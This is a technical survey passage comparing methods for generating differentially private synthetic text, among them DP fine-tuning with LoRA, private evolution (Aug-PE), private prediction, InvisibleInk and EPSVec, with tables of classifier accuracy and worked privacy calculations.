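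**The Prefix-LM loss.** Kurakin and colleagues changed less. The ordinary loss covers every token, including the prefix. If the prefix takes up the first k of n tokens, the Prefix-LM loss leaves them out:

ordinary loss: L = − Σ log P(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to n

Prefix-LM loss: L = − Σ log P(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), for i = k + 1 to n

The model still reads the prefix when it predicts the message, but it no longer learns to predict the prefix. Kurakin and colleagues argue that, under the ordinary loss, noisy gradients from the prefix tokens interfere with how the model responds to prompts. They believe this is why the two earlier groups needed extra losses. Clipping may also contribute, because it limits the length of each message's gradient and the ordinary loss uses part of that limit on the prefix.

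If so, the benefit should be largest for short texts. A prefix of 8 tokens is more than a third of the calendar complaint but under 2 per cent of a 500-token review. The Prefix-LM loss needs no extra computation and works with any number of labels, so it is a sensible default. One small advantage of the ordinary loss is that a model that learns to predict prefixes also learns the label proportions under DP, so the company could sample the labels from the model instead of releasing separate counts.

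### Full fine-tuning, prompt tuning and LoRA

Kurakin and colleagues used the Prefix-LM loss in all their experiments, but the quality of the corpus still depended heavily on which parameters they trained. They compared full fine-tuning and LoRA with prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a short sequence of numbers placed before the input. The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers trained on each generator's corpus. IMDB contains film reviews and Yelp contains reviews of businesses.

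| Generator training | Trained parameters | IMDB, ε = 1 | Yelp, ε = 1 | AG News, ε = 1 | AG News, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | 79.1 | 84.1 | 65.7 | 91.1 |
| Prompt tuning | tens of thousands | 88.1 | 94.1 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| LoRA | 20 million | 90.0 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 91.8 |

On AG News, full fine-tuning loses about 25 points when DP is added, while LoRA loses 2.4. Full fine-tuning beats prompt tuning without DP but does worse than it with DP.

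Kurakin and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters adds less noise in total. Prompt tuning adds the least noise but trains too few parameters for the model to adapt well, so they propose that an intermediate number works best and that LoRA is close to it.

Their figures only partly fit this explanation. If noise were the whole cause, full fine-tuning should improve as ε rises. On IMDB it does, from 79.1 per cent at ε = 1 to 84.0 at ε = 10. But on AG News it falls slightly, from 65.7 at ε = 1 to 65.3 at ε = 3 and 65.1 at ε = 10, and on Yelp it stays between 84.1 and 84.6. Something other than the amount of noise seems to limit performance on those two datasets, perhaps the clipping or the training settings. Li and colleagues had already shown for classifiers that full fine-tuning with DP can fail badly or do well depending on the choices made.

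Prompt tuning worked very poorly with DP at first, and ordinary hyperparameter tuning didn't help. The main cause was the prompt's starting values. The standard method starts from the embeddings of real words, but Kurakin and colleagues got far better results by starting from random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01.

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and got mixed results. At ε = 1, full fine-tuning gave slightly better classifiers for Yelp ratings (68.2 against 67.7 per cent), and LoRA gave slightly better ones for ratings of research papers (46.0 against 45.4). They also trained small language models on the synthetic text and measured how often these predicted the next word correctly. Full fine-tuning did better on medical abstracts, and LoRA did better on two sets of conversations. The 24-point gap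 on AG News therefore does not hold in general. LoRA is still the safer choice, since it never did much worse in these classification tests and sometimes did far better.

The size of the generator also matters. Yue and colleagues fully fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 at ε = 4 and trained classifiers on the generated text to predict Yelp ratings from one to five stars. Accuracy rose from 66.6 per cent with the smallest generator to 69.4 per cent with the largest. Without DP, the smallest generator led to an accuracy of 68.9 per cent, slightly lower than the largest achieved with DP.

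### Shorter texts and missing rare ones

Generators fine-tuned with DP tend to produce shorter texts. Yue and colleagues found that synthetic reviews were shorter than real ones even without DP, and that DP shortened them further. With GPT-2 Large, DP reduced the average length from 89.4 to 84.5, and the effect was stronger in smaller models. They tried maximum lengths of 128 and 512 tokens to check whether truncating long reviews before training was the cause, but the texts were still shorter. The same happened with the Microsoft feedback.

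A very small error in the model's chance of stopping can produce this effect. If that chance is the same after every token, an average length of 89.4 tokens corresponds to a 1.12 per cent chance of stopping, and an average of 84.5 to 1.18 per cent. Losing five tokens probably matters little for sorting complaints from praise, but it could matter more if customers tend to put the decisive detail at the end.

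The loss of rare content is more serious. Yue and colleagues used a language model to write differently worded reviews that mentioned Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant, and mixed them into the 1.9 million real reviews. They then counted how many synthetic reviews mentioned such paintings.

| Reviews added | Synthetic mentions without DP | Synthetic mentions at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0 |
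| 1,000 | 3,678 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 57,040 | 32,271 |

DP is supposed to hide what only a few people wrote, so the zero in the first row is expected. A thousand reviews should be enough to learn from without exposing anyone, but the subject still almost disappeared. With 10,000 reviews, the generator mentioned it about three times too often. A company that wants to detect a problem reported by a few hundred customers could therefore find almost no examples in its corpus. Accurate label counts would not help, because the generator has not learned what such messages look like. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern for labels, where DP harmed the smallest classes most.

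### A small generator with a private topic histogram

A label such as "complaint" leaves everything else about the text unspecified. CTCL, a method from Tan and colleagues, gives the generator more guidance and uses a much smaller generator, with 140 million parameters.

Most of the work uses public data. Tan and colleagues had a language model describe 430 million public documents by type, keywords and other features, and trained the generator to write each document from its description. They also sorted Wikipedia's pages into 1,300 topics, each with ten keywords.

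The company would then assign each private message to the nearest topic, release a noisy count for every topic, and fine-tune the generator with DP on pairs of keywords and messages. It would produce the corpus by generating texts for each topic in proportion to the noisy counts.

The public training helps mainly when the generator is trained with DP, because a generator that can already follow keywords has less to learn from noisy gradients. Tan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model trained on the synthetic text predicts text better. Without DP, keywords lowered perplexity from 63.1 to 49.3, and adding the public training lowered it only to 48.4. At ε = 1, keywords lowered it from 572.9 to 291.6, and adding the public training lowered it to 125.6.

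CTCL improves classification more when there is little private data. With about 8,400 reviews of research papers and ε = 1, a classifier trained on CTCL's corpus predicted which of five ratings a review gave with 46.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 25.7 per cent when the same small model generated the corpus without CTCL's additions. With 1.9 million Yelp reviews, the corresponding accuracies were 67.7 and 66.9 per cent, and a corpus from ordinary GPT-2 Small gave 67.9 per cent. A company with a million messages would gain little accuracy from CTCL, although it might still want the smaller model.

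Hu and colleagues criticise the fixed topics because topics from Wikipedia may not suit a company's messages, and because a small dataset leaves most of the 1,300 counts at zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 makes about half of those empty counts positive. If the company sets negative counts to zero, the noise across 1,300 nearly empty topics adds about 5,200 nonexistent documents to the total. That is negligible compared with 1.9 million reviews, but not compared with the 29,000 biology abstracts that Hu and colleagues used in one of their tests.

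### Private attributes followed by text

Hu and colleagues replace the fixed topics with a table of attributes designed for each dataset. The table for the biology abstracts has eight columns, including the research area, the organism studied and the type of data. The columns for customer messages might be the product, the type of problem, the tone and whether the customer wants a refund.

The ACTG method first uses a language model to fill in a table of attributes, with a row for every private text. AIM, an algorithm for private tables, uses part of the privacy budget to learn how the attributes occur together. ACTG uses the rest to fine-tune a generator with DP to write a text from a row of attributes. To make the corpus, the company samples artificial rows from AIM and has the generator write a text for each.

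Filling in the table uses no privacy budget, but it requires a language model to read every private record. Hu and colleagues treat this model as trusted. Their main experiments used Google's Gemini, but the advantage over other methods held when they switched to an open model, which a company could run on its own machines.

AIM reproduced the attributes much more accurately than a language model fine-tuned with DP to generate them. Hu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning uses privacy budget on every token, including the table's punctuation, while AIM uses it only on the attributes. The Prefix-LM loss helps for a similar reason, since it excludes tokens the generator never has to write.

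With the same 1-billion-parameter base model, ACTG did better than ordinary private fine-tuning and CTCL on biology abstracts and clinical notes, in both downstream classification and similarity to the real text. The full method, including the step described below, scored 20 per cent higher than earlier work on MAUVE, which measures how closely the distributions of generated and real text match. All these tests used biomedical text and one family of generators.

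Requesting more attributes also gives the generator more chances to make mistakes. On the biology abstracts, the generated text matched 66 per cent of the requested attributes without DP and 53 per cent with it. Hu and colleagues tried to improve the match with reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator for each attribute that a language model detects in its text. This needs no further privacy budget, because both the requests and the texts are synthetic.

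In the first attempt, the generator learned to write single sentences that mentioned all eight attributes but looked nothing like an abstract. Hu and colleagues then had the DP generator write several texts for each request and kept the one that best matched the request. Training on these selected texts alongside the reward kept the abstracts realistic and brought the match rate close to the rate achieved without DP. A company with only a few labels could use only the selection step, discarding texts that a language model classifies as not fitting their label.

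*DP-RFT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the private records. Each record counts as a vote for the synthetic text most similar to it, and the generator learns from the noisy vote totals instead of from the text of the records.

### Text diffusion models

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with random noise or a row of blanks and refines the whole text over many steps. Ochs and Habernal suspected that diffusion models would work well with DP-SGD because they learn by removing noise and had done well on private images.

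On a task of separating spam from other email at ε = 8, a classifier trained on the corpus from Phi-1.5, an ordinary language model, reached 85 per cent accuracy. Classifiers trained on corpora from the three diffusion models reached between 53 and 57 per cent, close to guessing. The corpus from one of these models, DiffuSeq, had given 94 per cent without DP, but with DP the model often repeated a single word. On sorting posts from mental-health forums into five classes at ε = 3, the corpus from the diffusion model GENIE gave the highest accuracy, 40 per cent. On two further tasks, nearly every classifier was close to guessing with either kind of generator.

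Two of the three diffusion models had little pre-training, and earlier work had used all three for texts about a sentence long, while the emails averaged 264 words. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the diffusion models of 2024 than about diffusion in general.

*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger pre-trained diffusion models without fine-tuning them. A public model first turns each private text into an embedding. Within each class, a DP algorithm groups similar embeddings and releases a noisy average for each group. A diffusion model then generates texts whose embeddings are close to these averages, and each text gets the label of the class its average came from.

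Each text starts as a row of blanks. At each step, the model generates many ways to fill them in, and the program picks the one whose embedding is closest to the target. It then blanks out some words again, half because they contribute least to the match and half because the model assigns them low probability. Because every record belongs to only one class, each class can use the full ε. The company fixes the number of texts per class in advance, so it doesn't need noisy label counts.

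Pang and colleagues tested classification on reviews from a 2026 machine-learning conference, which none of their models could have seen in pre-training. They generated 2,000 texts at ε = 1 and trained a classifier to predict scores on a five-level scale. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight.

| Diffusion model | Guided diffusion | DP-SGD with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
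| LLaDA-8B | 24.9 | 20.1 |
| Dream-7B | 28.7 | 29.2 |

The scores varied by two to four points between runs, so guided diffusion has no clear advantage here. All the scores are low for a task with five classes.

Its lead looked larger on medical abstracts, mostly because the comparison was with a privately fine-tuned diffusion model, a kind of model that handles DP-SGD badly. Small language models trained on its synthetic text predicted 32.7 per cent of next words correctly, against 25.5 per cent with text from the same diffusion model after private fine-tuning and 31.1 per cent with text from a privately fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller left-to-right model. The diffusion models may also have seen the abstracts in pre-training, since the abstracts were published first.

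Guided diffusion benefits little from a larger privacy budget. On the medical abstracts, accuracy was 32.7 per cent at ε = 1 and 32.5 per cent at ε = 4. The averages already contain little noise at ε = 1, and reducing the noise further gives the diffusion model no more detail about the private texts. Over the same range of ε, accuracy with Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned generator rose from 36.7 to 38.1 per cent on the same collection of abstracts, with a corpus of 400,000 texts.

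## Generating the corpus without private fine-tuning

DP fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights and gradients. *MAPLE* (Chien, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no commercial provider offers it for proprietary models. The alternatives leave the model unchanged and add noise to votes on finished texts, to the choice of each token, or to a numerical summary of the records.

### Private evolution

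In private evolution, a public model writes candidate texts without seeing any real record. The real records only help to decide which candidates survive. Researchers first used the method for images, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text as Aug-PE. For each label, the company would go through these steps:

1. Prompt the model for candidates, for example complaints about the calendar.
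2. Turn the candidates and the real messages into embeddings.
3. Count each real message as one vote for the candidate with the nearest embedding.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every candidate's count, including counts of zero.
5. Keep the candidates with the highest noisy counts.
6. Have the model write variations of these winners, by paraphrasing them or filling in blanked-out words.
7. Return to step 2 with the winners and their variations.

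After the last round, the winning texts form the corpus. The original method drew texts at random in proportion to their votes, which produced duplicates. Aug-PE instead ranks texts by votes and tries several variations of each. With GPT-2 and no noise, these changes raised a classifier's accuracy on Yelp star ratings from 44.9 to 67.5 per cent.

Suppose 800 of the company's million messages are complaints about the calendar. The model has written six candidates, the company will keep three, and the noise has a standard deviation of 15. The votes and noise below are invented.

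| Candidate | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments vanish after the update | 430 | −12 | 418 | Yes |
| Reminders arrive an hour late | 255 | +17 | 272 | Yes |
| I can't share my calendar | 92 | −21 | 71 | Yes |
| Holidays show on the wrong day | 14 | +6 | 20 | No |
| The screen reader skips the week view | 9 | −18 | −9 | No |
| The calendar is the wrong shade of blue | 0 | +22 | 22 | No |

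With noise of this size, the candidate with 92 votes would fall below the one with 14 only about once in 8,500 rounds, but a candidate with 9 votes would fall below one with none about a third of the time. The next round starts from the three winners, so screen readers disappear from the corpus unless a variation of a winner happens to mention them.

Each round uses some of the privacy budget. One message changes one count by 1, so a single round at ε = 1 and δ = 7 × 10⁻⁸ needs noise with a standard deviation of about 4.75. The noise must grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so ten rounds need a standard deviation of about 15. More rounds bring the candidates closer to the real messages but make each vote less reliable.

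Generating more candidates also leaves fewer votes for each one. In one setting with GPT-2, Xie and colleagues generated seven candidates for every text they wanted to keep. For a corpus of 2,000 reviews of research papers, that means 14,000 candidates and 8,396 votes, one per real review, or an average of 0.6 votes per candidate.

The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-base classifiers trained on the synthetic text at ε = 1. The corpora contained 5,000 Yelp reviews or 2,000 paper reviews. Xie and colleagues treated the labels as public, so the privacy guarantee does not cover them.

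| Generator and method | Yelp stars | Yelp business type | Paper rating | Paper research area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, DP fine-tuning | 68.7 | 74.6 | 32.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, Aug-PE | 66.5 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 38.1 |
| GPT-3.5, Aug-PE | 66.8 | 74.7 | 43.1 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, Aug-PE | 67.6 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 43.6 |

With the same generator, the two methods perform similarly. On paper ratings, always choosing the most common rating gives an accuracy of 32.0 per cent, and classifiers trained on text from GPT-2 Large did almost no better with either method. The stronger models did much better, but mostly because of their prior training. GPT-3.5's first candidates, before any voting, gave an accuracy of 42.0 per cent on paper ratings, and all the rounds of voting without noise raised this only to 43.5. Voting helped more with research areas, where accuracy rose from 34.4 to 45.4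 per cent, and with Yelp stars, where it rose from 62.3 to 67.9.

Private fine-tuning can still give better results on small datasets. At the same ε, CTCL's small generator scored 46.2 per cent on paper ratings, higher than any method in the table.

### A better starting point for private evolution

Paraphrasing rarely changes the subject of a text. In an example from Chien and colleagues, a review about pizza is unlikely to become one about a Japanese restaurant, however often the model rewrites it. If the first candidates are far from the real records, private evolution needs more rounds, which require more noise, and it may never produce texts on the right subjects.

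MAPLE, the method of Chien and colleagues, uses about a tenth of the privacy budget to learn a table of attributes with AIM, the same algorithm that ACTG uses. The prompts for the first candidates include synthetic rows from this table and up to ten real examples, chosen from 50 that their owners donated without privacy protection. MAPLE then runs a few rounds of Aug-PE. Chien and colleagues report that, with Qwen2.5-7B, MAPLE did better than Aug-PE on biology abstracts and on classifying paper reviews at every ε they tested, from 1 upwards. Using just the attributes or just the examples helped only slightly.

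MAPLE also protects the labels, because they are part of the private table. But like ACTG, it requires a language model to process every private record, which ordinary private evolution does not.

*DP-RFT* trains the generator on such votes. It reports that this closes the gap between private evolution and DP fine-tuning for news articles, meeting transcripts and medical abstracts.

### Private prediction

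Private prediction puts real records into the model's prompts and applies differential privacy as the model generates each token. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) made the method efficient enough to produce thousands of texts. Earlier versions had produced fewer than ten at reasonable values of ε.

The company divides its messages into separate batches of about 250, so that all the messages in a batch have the same label. It puts each message into its own prompt, which asks for a similar text. For each prompt, the model gives a score, or logit, to every possible next token. The program clips the scores, averages them over the batch and samples one token from the result. It then adds that token to every prompt in the batch and repeats the process until the text is complete.

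Clipping limits the influence of any one message:

clip(zᵢ) = max(−c, zᵢ − max(z) + c)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and max(z) is the highest score for that prompt. The formula shifts the scores so that the highest equals c, then raises any score below −c to −c. The probability of sampling a token is proportional to exp(average score / τ), where τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random.

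Amin and colleagues generated good text with c = 10, τ = 2 and batches of 250. One message can then change an average score by at most 10/250, or 0.04, and the probability of any next token by at most about 4 per cent. If only one message contains a certain phone number, the other 249 make its digits unlikely to be generated. The method adds no separate noise to the scores because the random choice of token provides the privacy.

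Each token reveals a little more about the batch. If r is the number of tokens sampled this way from one batch of size s, a simple form of the guarantee is

ρ = (r/2) · (c / (sτ))²

ε = ρ + √(4ρ · log(1/δ))

The table shows the results of these formulas with the settings above and δ = 10⁻⁶, assuming 100 tokens per text. Because the batches share no records, the whole corpus has the same ε as a single batch.

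| Tokens per batch | ε | Texts from a million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 4,000 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 40,000 |
| 4,000 | 7.4 | 160,000 |

Generating four times as much text roughly doubles ε. A company with only 10,000 messages has 40 batches, so at ε = 1.1 it would get 40 texts. With DP fine-tuning, it could generate as many texts as it liked after training.

Some tokens need no private information, such as the "of" in "instead of". Amin and colleagues therefore run an extra, public prompt that contains no real record. If a noisy test shows that the public prompt's predictions are close to those of the private batch, the program samples the token from the public prediction, and the token does not count towards r. This helps most with structured text. When they generated film records in a fixed data format at ε = 1, the public prompt raised the number of records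 from 94 to 893 and the share in the correct format from 74 to 93 per cent.

Amin and colleagues used Gemma 1.1 2B as the generator. They put 64 synthetic news articles, generated at ε = 1, into the prompt of a small GPT-3 model and asked it to classify other articles from AG News. It reached 78.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.7 per cent when the prompt held 64 real articles. They also trained BERT classifiers on larger synthetic corpora. In some cases these matched or beat classifiers trained on data from Kurakin and colleagues' fully fine-tuned generator, but they did worse than classifiers trained on data from the best DP fine-tuned generators.

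### Reducing the loss per token

Most of a token's score reflects grammar and general knowledge, which the model has without seeing any private record. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, therefore clip only the difference between the private and public scores:

new score = public score + clip(private score − public score)

In this formula, clipping limits the difference to between −C and C. On medical notes, the differences had about a tenth of the spread of the full scores. A limit of about 1 left more than 95 per cent of the differences unchanged, whereas clipping the full scores needed a limit of about 8. The privacy loss per token depends on the limit divided by the batch size, so the company can use batches an eighth as large with the same privacy loss. Each text then needs fewer model calls, and the same records yield more texts.

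InvisibleInk also avoids very unlikely tokens, which often make private text incoherent. It samples only from the public model's k most likely tokens and a few just below that cut-off. The set of allowed tokens depends only on the public scores, so this step uses no privacy budget.

*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) groups similar records into the same batch, because their next-word predictions tend to agree. If a batch mixes complaints about calendars and invoices, the average prediction may suit neither. The method also replaces the average with the median, which changes little when one record is removed from a batch whose predictions mostly agree. Vinod and colleagues point out that the tighter guarantee for the median depends on the data and is known only after generation, so the company cannot set it in advance.

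### A single private steering vector

EPSVec uses the privacy budget before generation starts. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPSVec*, summarise how real texts differ from the model's own texts as a direction in the model's internal representation, called a dataset vector. For complaints, the company would take these steps:

1. Have the model write one synthetic complaint for each of 500 real ones.
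2. Run both sets through the model and average its internal activations over the tokens of each text.
3. Subtract each synthetic text's average from that of its real partner, and clip the difference to a maximum length C.
4. Average the 500 differences, add Gaussian noise and rescale the result to a length of 1.
5. Add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations at every token while it writes new complaints.

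The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common, such as the fact that both consist of complaints, and leaves their differences in style and subject. With C = 5.5 and 500 records, one record can shift the average by at most 2C/500, or 0.022. If the company draws the 500 at random from a much larger class, any given record probably isn't used, which strengthens the privacy guarantee. The vector can then steer the generation of any number of texts of any length without further privacy loss.

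EPSVec also places two synthetic examples in every prompt. It selects them with one round of private voting at ε = 0.1, much as in private evolution.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared several methods by generating 2,000 texts with Llama-3.1-8B and training BERT on them. The table shows accuracy at ε = 5. The Yelp task here has only two classes, the biology task has four topics, and the paper reviews recommend either acceptance or rejection.

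| Method | IMDB | Yelp | Biology abstracts | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug-PE | 73.1 | 81.6 | 23.8 | 50.9 |
| Private prediction | 57.4 | 91.0 | 26.9 | 50.0 |
| Private prediction with clustering | 54.2 | 91.3 | 26.7 | 49.9 |
| InvisibleInk | 78.7 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 61.7 |
| EPSVec, instruction-tuned model | 86.9 | 75.8 | 86.4 | 67.6 |
| EPSVec, base model | 84.3 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 66.4 |
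| Real data without DP | 90.7 | 93.6 | 91.8 | 73.2 |

An instruction-tuned model is a pre-trained base model that has been trained further to follow requests. At ε = 3, EPSVec's figures changed by at most two points.

Dataset size explains much of the pattern. Yelp has 560,000 reviews, enough for private prediction to generate the full corpus. The other datasets have between 11,000 and 25,000 texts, and both versions of private prediction ran out of privacy budget before generating 2,000 synthetic texts. Their results on these smaller datasets are close to guessing.

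The figures for Aug-PE are less reliable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prompted the base model for film reviews without using any private data, and a classifier trained on those reviews scored 83.2 per cent on IMDB. Aug-PE scored ten points lower, although it also starts from prompted texts. Its use of the instruction-tuned model may explain part of the difference, but its accuracy on four biology topics was close to chance, which suggests that the settings were wrong for Aug-PE.

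In the same test, the steering vector contributed little to accuracy on IMDB. With the base model, the two privately selected examples alone gave 86.3 per cent at ε = 0.1, and adding the vector at ε = 3 lowered this to 84.7. With the instruction-tuned model, the vector raised accuracy from 84.4 to 86.8. It made the generated reviews resemble real ones much more closely, raising MAUVE with the base model from 28.6 to 67.8. On Yelp, the vector's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about two points with Llama to a gain of nine with Gemma.

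### Private embeddings and private seeds

EPSVec summarises each class as one direction. Pang and colleagues instead release several noisy average embeddings per class and turn them into text with guided diffusion. The conversion loses some meaning. In a test without privacy noise, the typical similarity between the generated text's embedding and its target (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.91 for Yahoo Answers questions but only 0.60 for film reviews.

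*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies the same idea to texts that stay on users' devices. A random projection reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, and a grid divides the resulting space into cells. The system ignores cells with few texts and releases a noisy average for each of the others. One model turns the averages into text, and GPT-2 paraphrases it. Users take part in only two short phases instead of many rounds of voting, and no single server sees their texts.

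This convenience comes with lower accuracy. On five-star Yelp ratings, RoBERTa classifiers trained on the synthetic text reached at most 32 per cent at ε = 4 and 45 per cent at ε = 8, while those trained on text from Aug-PE with GPT-2 reached 49 and 51 per cent. Bao and colleagues did not let either method use labels in its prompts, which probably explains why Aug-PE did much worse here than in Xie and colleagues' tests. A company that already holds all its messages has little reason to accept the lower accuracy. However, the method gives unusual messages extra protection, since it is designed not to produce text close to a message with few neighbours.

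In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), Ma and Rajtmajer start from individual records instead of groups. They mask obvious identifiers in a real text, have a model write five versions that are more abstract, and use noisy similarity scores to choose one. A language model then writes variations of that version, and filters remove texts too close to the original.

The DP proof covers only the choice among the five versions. If all five mention that a customer is the only vet on a small island, every possible choice reveals it. The ε for this method therefore does not measure the protection of the whole corpus and is not comparable with the other values in this section. Ma and Rajtmajer measured next-word prediction instead of topic or rating classification. At ε between 1 and 4, Aug-PE did better than their method with both GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4.

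### Choosing a generation method

The choice depends first on what access the company has to a model and how many records it holds.

| Method | Access to the model | Private records needed | Further text after the private step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP fine-tuning | Weights and gradients | Usually tens of thousands | No extra privacy loss |
| Private evolution | Ordinary text interface | Enough for common subjects to collect dozens of votes | Paraphrases only |
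| Private prediction | Scores for every next token | Hundreds per batch, or fewer with InvisibleInk | Uses more privacy budget |
| EPSVec | Weights and internal activations | About 500 per class in the tests | No extra privacy loss |
| Private embeddings | An embedding model and a way to turn embeddings into text | Dozens of similar texts per group | Paraphrases only |

Before using any of these private methods, the company should prompt a public model for labelled texts and train a classifier on those. This uses no privacy budget, and the results for film reviews and paper ratings show that it can perform nearly as well as the private methods. A private method is worth using only if it clearly improves on that classifier.

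DP fine-tuning with LoRA is the best first choice when there are at least tens of thousands of messages and the hardware to train a model. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that it gives the highest quality with enough data and computing power. The other methods have come closest to matching it on reviews and similar text that public models already write well.

Private evolution is the natural choice if the strongest suitable model is available only through a text interface. The provider sees only synthetic text if the company computes the embeddings itself. But the votes only select from text the model can write, so they cannot add facts it never learned. A weak public model or an unfamiliar subject is therefore a good reason to fine-tune instead. On medical abstracts at ε = 1, with GPT-2 Large as the generator, next-word accuracy was 27.2 per cent with Aug-PE and 31.1 per cent with DP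 fine-tuning.

EPSVec is the most promising option for a company with a few hundred messages per class and a model it can run itself. So far the evidence comes mainly from a comparison by EPSVec's developers, which did not include DP fine-tuning. InvisibleInk came close to EPSVec on biology abstracts and did better on Yelp.

Private prediction suits structured records, where many tokens use none of the privacy budget, and cases where the company needs only a few examples quickly. Because the prompts contain the real messages, the company has to run the model itself or trust whoever does.

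## Training and tuning a classifier on the synthetic corpus

Before training BERT on the synthetic corpus, the company must decide how much text to generate, which texts to keep and which training settings to use. Most of these decisions use no privacy budget, but a few rely on the real messages in ways that are easy to miss.

### How much text to generate

Kurakin and colleagues used a prompt-tuned generator at ε = 1 to produce up to six times as many film reviews as the 22,500 in their real training set. They trained two classifiers on the synthetic reviews, BERT and a small convolutional network that detects short word patterns and has no pre-training.

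| Corpus size relative to the real data | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.2 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| Convolutional network | 83.2 | 84.3 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 85.8 |

The extra text adds no private information, but it helps because the classifier learns from a finite sample of what the generator can write. In a small sample, a neutral word may appear mostly in negative reviews by chance, and the classifier may treat it as a sign of a negative review. These chance patterns average out as the corpus grows, but the generator's errors remain, so the gains level off. The convolutional network gains more than BERT, probably because it has to learn word meanings from the corpus, while BERT learned them in pre-training.

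A better generator can improve accuracy more than a larger corpus. In a separate test with prompt tuning, replacing a 1-billion-parameter generator with the 8-billion-parameter one raised BERT's accuracy from 83.2 to 86.2 per cent and the convolutional network's from 76.9 to 83.2 per cent.

The sampling settings also affect accuracy. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes the generator favour likely words, reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 85.3 to 80.7 per cent. Raising it to 1.4 barely affected BERT but reduced the convolutional network's accuracy from 84.2 to 60.0 per cent. Restricting each choice to the 100 most likely tokens raised that network's accuracy back to 83.3 per cent. Kurakin and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1 with no restriction on token choice, although Ponomareva and colleagues cite other work in which excluding unlikely tokens gave better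 text.

### Label balance

The company can add examples of rare classes without further privacy loss, whether it fixes the label proportions in advance or bases them on noisy counts. The added examples cannot supply details that the generator failed to learn.

A classifier trained on a balanced corpus also predicts rare classes too often. If the texts within each class are realistic, the company can correct for this by rescaling the predicted probabilities:

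corrected P(label | text) ∝ P(label | text) · (real share of label / synthetic share of label)

Suppose complaints make up 30 per cent of real messages but 50 per cent of the synthetic corpus, and the classifier gives a message a 60 per cent chance of being a complaint. The correction multiplies each class's probability by its share of real messages divided by its share of the corpus. This gives 0.6 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.36 for a complaint and 0.4 × 0.7/0.5 = 0.56 for anything else. Dividing 0.36 by the total of 0.92 gives a corrected chance of 39 per cent, so the predicted label changes from complaint to non-complaint.

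The three datasets that Kurakin and colleagues used have nearly equal classes, so their results provide little evidence about unequal ones. When classes are unequal, the company should compare its classifier with one that gives every text the most common label. *SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for sentences from cancer research with ten possible labels. Giving every sentence the most common label scored 9.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed labels and false alarms. BERT-large scored 9.7 after training on text from a DP fine-tuned generator at ε = 1, compared with 71.7 after training on the real sentences.

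### Filtering the corpus

Filtering is free of privacy cost only if it doesn't use the real messages again.

| Operation | Uses real messages again? |
|---|---|
| Remove duplicates and very short texts | No |
| Have staff read the texts and correct their labels | No |
| Discard texts that a public model thinks have the wrong label | No |
| Relabel texts with a classifier trained on real messages without DP | Yes |
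| Keep the texts most similar to real messages | Yes |
| Delete texts that match a real message | Yes |

The last operation makes the corpus depend on real messages without adding any noise, even though it looks like a privacy precaution. If the generator often writes "Please cancel my subscription" and that sentence is missing from the corpus, a reader could infer that a customer wrote it.

Filters can also remove useful variety. Kurakin and colleagues generated several candidates for each text and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. On Yelp reviews generated at a temperature of 0.6, keeping the most likely of four candidates lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.6 to 88.3 per cent. At a temperature of 1, it made almost no difference.

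### Resampling to match the real messages

Some filters are worth paying for. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a generator with DP on 180,000 requests that people had typed to chatbots, and sampled a million synthetic ones. They then selected a subset that better matched the real requests:

1. Turn the synthetic requests into embeddings and group them into 1,000 clusters.
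2. Assign each real request to the nearest cluster and count the requests in each.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every count.
4. Sample synthetic requests from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

Only the second step uses the real data. Clusters contain an average of 180 real requests, so noise of 10 has little effect. The clusters with the fewest real requests had no coherent subject, so the procedure also removes some of the generator's failures.

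The total ε rose only from 5.94 to 5.98. The rules for combining private steps explain why this is so cheap. Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, describe a measure of privacy loss, μ, which equals 1/σ when one record can change the noisy result by at most 1. Two steps combine as

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²)

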